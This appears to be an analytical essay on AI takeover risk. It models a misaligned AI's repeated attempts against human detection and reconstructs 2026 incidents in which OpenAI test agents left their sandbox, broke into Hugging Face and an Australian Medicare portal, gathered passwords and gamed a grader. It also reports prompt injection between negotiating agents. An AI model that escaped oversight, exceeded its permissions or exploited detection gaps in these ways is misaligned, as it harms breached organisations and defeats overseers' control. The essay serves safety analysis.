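An opponent, unlike a survey participant, has a reason to be hard to predict. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The models were competitive with classic strategies and often reasoned about the other player's intentions. They also had recognisable styles, with Google's models exploiting cooperative opponents and OpenAI's continuing to cooperate even when others took advantage of them.

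Payne then had three newer models play out nuclear crises against one another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he reports that they considered whether an opponent's threats were credible and sometimes tried to deceive it. This is evidence that models can adapt to an opponent within a game. But no model ever surrendered, however badly the crisis was going, whereas human leaders have often backed down when facing disaster. An AI that learned about crises only by playing against such models would mispredict how a frightened government would behave.

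An AI can practise negotiating against copies of itself as many times as needed, but some of what it learns will apply only to those copies. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents whose instructions people had written. Warm agents did well, which is consistent with theories of human negotiation. Some agents also did well by using prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message so that the other model obeys them. This tactic wouldn't work on a human negotiator.

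Better prediction doesn't help against an opponent who acts at random. If a goalkeeper dives left or right on the toss of a coin, a striker will guess correctly half the time, however intelligent the striker is. People are poor at inventing random sequences, so an AI might find patterns in the dives of a goalkeeper who doesn't use a coin. Suppose auditors choose 10% of a company's payments at random and can recognise a suspicious one when they see it. A plan that needs 20 suspicious payments then has only a 12% chance of going undetected (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

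Competition can remove patterns even when nobody is trying to be random. AI Impacts gives the example of markets, where traders look for regularities and respond to them, so a regularity may disappear once they find it. But a government can't make every decision at random. It has to publish its laws and usually follows its own procedures, and a patient AI could plan around both.

### Plans that need less prediction

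A planner can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a plan that works whatever the other side does. Suppose an opponent has two possible responses. A clever plan succeeds 90% of the time if the AI has guessed the response correctly and 10% of the time if it hasn't. A plain plan succeeds 60% of the time either way. If the AI guesses correctly with probability *q*, the clever plan succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which is higher than 60% only when *q* is above 62.5%. At the 56% accuracy a digital twin might give, the clever plan succeeds about 55% of the time, so the plain plan is better.

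The difficulty of predicting individuals, like chaos, is therefore a much weaker objection when an AI earns money, collects useful information or makes itself hard to replace, because these steps help it under many of the ways people might respond. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay similarly argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose simple, short-term plans where it did have an advantage.

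The method used in the persuasion experiments needs little prediction. The AI used the same general approach with everyone and beat the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. That is enough for winning a vote or selling a product, since nobody has to know in advance which people will say yes.

Secrecy requires everyone involved to keep quiet, so a good average isn't enough. If 100 people each have an independent 99% chance of keeping quiet about what they have seen, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. An AI that involved many people would need to predict which individuals were likely to talk.

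## Failed attempts and the time they give humans

The critics expect people to notice an AI's failed attempts and step in. But people may miss a failure or mistake it for an ordinary bug, and then the AI can try again, knowing a little more.

### A model of repeated attempts

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. An AI makes repeated attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. After each failure, there is a probability *d* that people notice and end the effort. Otherwise the AI tries again from the same position.

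The first attempt succeeds with probability *r*. With probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) it fails and nothing happens, which leaves the AI with the same overall chance of success, *P*, that it had at the start. So:

*P* = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*P*, which gives *P* = *r* / (*r* + *d*(1 − *r*))

Each attempt has probability *r* + *d* − *rd* of ending the effort, through success or discovery. The average number of attempts is therefore 1 / (*r* + *d* − *rd*), and the average length of the effort is that number times the cycle time.

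| Success per attempt (*r*) | Failures that end the effort (*d*) | Eventual success (*P*) | Average attempts | Length at one hour each | Length at three weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 1.9 | 2 hours | 6 weeks |
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 10.3 | 10 hours | 31 weeks |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 2 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 16.8 | 17 hours | 50 weeks |

A plan that fails 19 times in 20 will still eventually work about half the time if the AI keeps trying and people stop it after only one failure in 20. So even if an AI's first attempts at something new would almost certainly fail, that isn't enough to rule out eventual success. If *r* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that people detect a failure and stop the AI, then the odds of eventual success are roughly *r* to *d* when *r* is small. Halving *d* therefore helps the AI about as much as doubling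 *r*.

The AI's effort also lasts longest when people are bad at noticing failed attempts. In the second row, an AI whose attempts take three weeks each works for 31 weeks on average, and nobody knows about it for nearly all of that time.

A long effort can still fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose developers replace the AI after 26 weeks on average, and its successor doesn't continue the plan. The chance of success in the second row then falls from 51% to about 25% if each attempt takes three weeks, but hardly changes if each takes an hour.

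### Learning, copies and slow detection

In the model, the AI learns nothing from failure. Suppose instead that each failure raises its chance of success on later attempts by five percentage points. If people stop the AI after 5% of its failures, its overall chance of success rises from 51% to 81%, and the average number of attempts falls from ten to fewer than five. If they stop it after half of its failures, its overall chance rises only from 10% to 16%, because it rarely gets enough attempts to benefit from what it learns. People can also learn from the AI's failures, but only from those they notice.

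The AI might also make all its attempts at once. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and they take no longer than a single attempt. If people notice half of all failures, they will almost certainly notice at least one of these, but by then another attempt may have succeeded. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. Many plans also have only one target, and a failed attempt on it would alert everyone there.

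The delay between a failure and its discovery may matter more than either of these. Suppose people eventually notice every failure but need eight weeks to recognise the first one and stop the AI. If each attempt takes a day, the AI can make 56 attempts and has a 94% chance of succeeding. If each takes three weeks, it can finish only two, and its chance is about 10%. So slow physical experiments, such as those that depend on a factory delivering a new chip, could protect people even when detection is poor, as long as detection doesn't take even longer than the experiments.

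### The Hugging Face intrusion

Until 2026 there was little real-world evidence about how quickly people would notice an AI acting without permission. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) make it possible to reconstruct what people noticed and when:

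- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw agents using internet access that the company had disallowed, and saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using the message board. Staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents caused an outage. It had repaired and rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, but agents regained internet access that same day.
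- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been the target of an attack.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the attack to its own agents. It said so publicly the next day.

Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed part of the problem three times before the attack. According to CyberScoop, the company says that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. In the model, *d* combines the chances that somebody sees a failure, understands it and then stops the AI, and each step can go wrong separately. If those chances are 80%, 50% and 50%, people stop the AI after only 20% of its failures, although they see 80% of them. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board that the internal team had seen in May.

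The agents worked much faster than the people investigating them. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. That is one action every 12 seconds on average, though many agents were working at once and most actions were small steps, not complete attempts.

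Hugging Face did better than OpenAI at noticing the intrusion. Its security team, working with its own AI agents, found it and shut it down, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox*. The company suspected that the attack came from a leading AI laboratory, its co-founder says in TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, but it didn't know which one. Shutting OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face didn't stop them elsewhere, and between 13 and 19 July they got further into OpenAI's internal systems.

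The incident also includes an example of a data gap. Some agents had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's internal version didn't check the method. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct answer, and in many cases they continued the attack for days without improving their scores. They lacked a current fact about their own situation, much as the critics would expect, but the mistake gave them a reason to do more damage.

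### Cases that took longer to find

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It broke in early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), after another agency's system refused it some data. It copied non-public health statistics and internal files, but the government believes it didn't reach any personal data.

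Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

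The delay totaled 92 days. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 54 days and knew about it for the next 29 without telling the agency. The last nine days passed inside the government. About two-fifths of the delay came after someone had found the problem, so better monitoring alone would not have eliminated the delay.

Anthropic took even longer to find one of its cases. Over the summer it disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems during security tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company found them by using AI to search 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, involving Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic came across it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. According to Axios, Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing.

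| Incident | Date | Discovery | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | A team noticed in late May, but OpenAI grasped the significance only after the alert of 19 July | About 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the source on 20 July | At most 5 days, or 9 days to the source |
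| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI found it by 12 August, and the agency saw the email on 11 September | 54 days, or 84 days for the victim |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |

The eight-week delay in the example above is therefore realistic for a developer that isn't watching closely. But detection can improve quickly. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests and had an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he credited these measures with helping OpenAI warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company responsible, but the delay was much shorter than the earlier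 83 days.

### How people responded

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It took these measures partly because it was also worried about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. Some research then resumed under stricter rules, including automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models.

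OpenAI also now gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. On 27 June, before this rule, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is a clear improvement, but at the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take almost 150 actions in half an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

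Another pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents escaped through previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. People learned from a small failure before a bigger one happened, as critics of takeover scenarios hope they will.

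Governments moved more slowly. On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted the recommendations of an urgent review of the Medicare breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations are only for officials to consider requiring AI companies to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue, with no legal duty or starting date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* nevertheless reports that companies will have to do this. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). As of December it still expected to introduce the legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach.

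The response time *R* can be half an hour for a company that has already decided what to do and more than half a year for a parliament that hasn't. If an AI can make several attempts a day, only people who already have the authority and the means to stop it could respond in time, though a new law could still protect people against later AIs.

### Why these cases are an imperfect guide

None of these incidents was an attempt at takeover. The agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to cheat on a test, and the Medicare agent was trying to finish a research task. Many of the agents taking the test were stuck on very hard problems and wouldn't give up. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

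Some of their behaviour still resembled what people fear from a misaligned AI. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Others recognised that the group was doing something wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of an AI planning a takeover might not disagree in this way.

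The delays could be misleading in either direction. A misaligned AI that wanted lasting control would presumably try harder to hide than agents that caused an outage and left messages for one another, so people might take longer to notice it. But OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test and wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. In a later experiment, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when given the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with.

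OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may not detect a new attack as early.

The sample's biggest problem is that it contains only incidents somebody found. An intrusion from June 2026 that nobody discovers until 2028 would be missing from every list compiled in 2026, so the known cases make the typical delay look too short. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents the company now knows about, and any others still hidden would lower that share.

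Later searches found more cases. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outside investigators found ten more websites that the agents had used to communicate, although ITPro compares that activity to spam rather than hacking. OpenAI says it has found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions on Australian sites, but its earlier search showed that such a result can be wrong.

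Nobody can work out *r* or *d* from these incidents, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. But the incidents show that detection can be at least as bad as it was at a leading AI company, where agents that made little effort to hide could break the company's rules for about eight weeks before it understood what was going on.

### Whether harm appears first in small forms

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", a visible but limited failure that could move people to act before something worse happens. Before the attack, Cotra and Narayanan had disagreed about whether such warnings are likely to come in time, but both wanted AI to develop in a way that provided them. Cotra wanted this because, if AI needs a lot of real-world data for each job, dangerous abilities should first cause small harms that people can practise dealing with.

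Narayanan expected gradual progress partly because he thinks AI develops that way by default, and partly because people can choose to study it in ways that reveal problems early. He compared the result to an immune system, because if weak models escape and cause trouble, people can build defences and strengthen them as models improve. He worried that some safety measures would work until a very capable model overcame them all at once, leaving people with no experience of smaller failures.

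He also argued that without some gradual, observable sign of danger, calling for drastic action would be like demanding costly preparations in case aliens landed tomorrow. That is a good reason to want warnings, and governments may well need them before they can justify strict rules, but it isn't evidence that the warnings will come.

Cotra thought AI could plausibly develop much more abruptly. If companies kept their best systems mainly for AI research, as she feared, the first serious harm might be very large. She also questioned whether people could rely on some AIs to restrain others, because misaligned systems might work together.

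The events of 2026 fit parts of both views. Narayanan can point out that a limited failure came first and that people took it seriously. He had also said that defences would have to operate in seconds instead of days, and Hugging Face did use AI agents to find the intruders. But his 2025 claim that cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place" now looks too optimistic. OpenAI also never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so outsiders couldn't have learned of its abilities by using the company's products, and found out because it attacked somebody. This is close to the situation that worried Cotra, though the harm was much smaller than she feared.

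Cotra suggested watching how AI companies use their systems internally, to get warnings without waiting for an attack. If those systems were managing teams and moving large sums of money, outsiders would know that big changes might be coming. Narayanan said this evidence would substantially change his views, and he strongly supported collecting it. He also accepted that some form of pause could be justified if a convincing trial found that AI could guide school students through making smallpox, provided the pause would keep the ability away from attackers.

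If many misaligned AIs exist, the most overconfident one is likely to act first, which is another reason to expect warning shots. Suppose each needs eight years to prepare, and their estimates of that time average eight years with a standard deviation of two. With a hundred independent AIs, the first would act after about three years on average, long before it was ready. With only three, the first would act after a little more than six. But copies of one model might all make the same estimate, in which case a hundred copies would give no more warning than one.

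A weak attempt might also persuade people that misaligned AI is easy to defeat, or lead them to fix only the weakness it exploited and not the underlying problem. In a small example, the repairs of early July 2026 closed one way onto the internet, but the agents found another as soon as the system was running again.

### Who gets only one try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that humans have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently dangerous misaligned AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Failures of weaker systems can help people prepare, but people can't be sure that what worked on those systems will work on a more dangerous one.

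The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the phrase in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties it to the first time AIs could take over if they tried, and he separates the danger of one AI acting alone from that of many AIs seeking power together or in parallel. He thinks people should aim never to put a single AI in that position, and that it is plausible they could succeed. He thinks the same situation would be harder to prevent with many AIs if people use very capable agents throughout the economy.

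A misaligned AI may get only one try too. If its failure leads people to shut down every copy, it can't use what it has learned. In the model, *d* is then 100% and the AI's chance of success is *r*, or 5% in the first example. The incidents of 2026 suggest that people shouldn't count on catching every failure. And if they shut down only the AI that failed, others can still try. If fourteen AIs each make one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. One AI has the same chance if people catch only 5% of its failures.

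The AI has an advantage in timing because it can wait for a good opportunity, while people have to be ready all the time. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers may replace it or improve their defences.

Defenders can often practise without risking a disaster, which is much harder for a covert attacker. They can put the same model in the same test thousands of times, and it normally remembers nothing from one run to the next. They can also set AI agents to look for weaknesses, as OpenAI did during its September pause, and fix whatever those agents find. This practice is less useful if a model behaves differently when it knows that people are testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and spent a lot of effort reasoning about how it would be graded, although their conclusions were wrong.

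However, an attack that is new to the AI is usually new to the defenders too. They have no records showing what its early signs look like, and a real alert is easy to miss among many false ones. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Only about one alert in 100 would then be real, and staff used to correctly dismissing the others might well dismiss it too.

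Defenders can partly get around their lack of data by enforcing simple limits. An alarm that goes off whenever a supposedly isolated agent contacts the internet doesn't require anyone to know what the agent is planning. OpenAI says it caught the New South Wales intrusion this way. Such limits work best when an agent has a narrow task and a clear list of things it may do. An AI with permission to run a business could do far more without crossing them, because its job would require it to send money, hire people and contact strangers every day.
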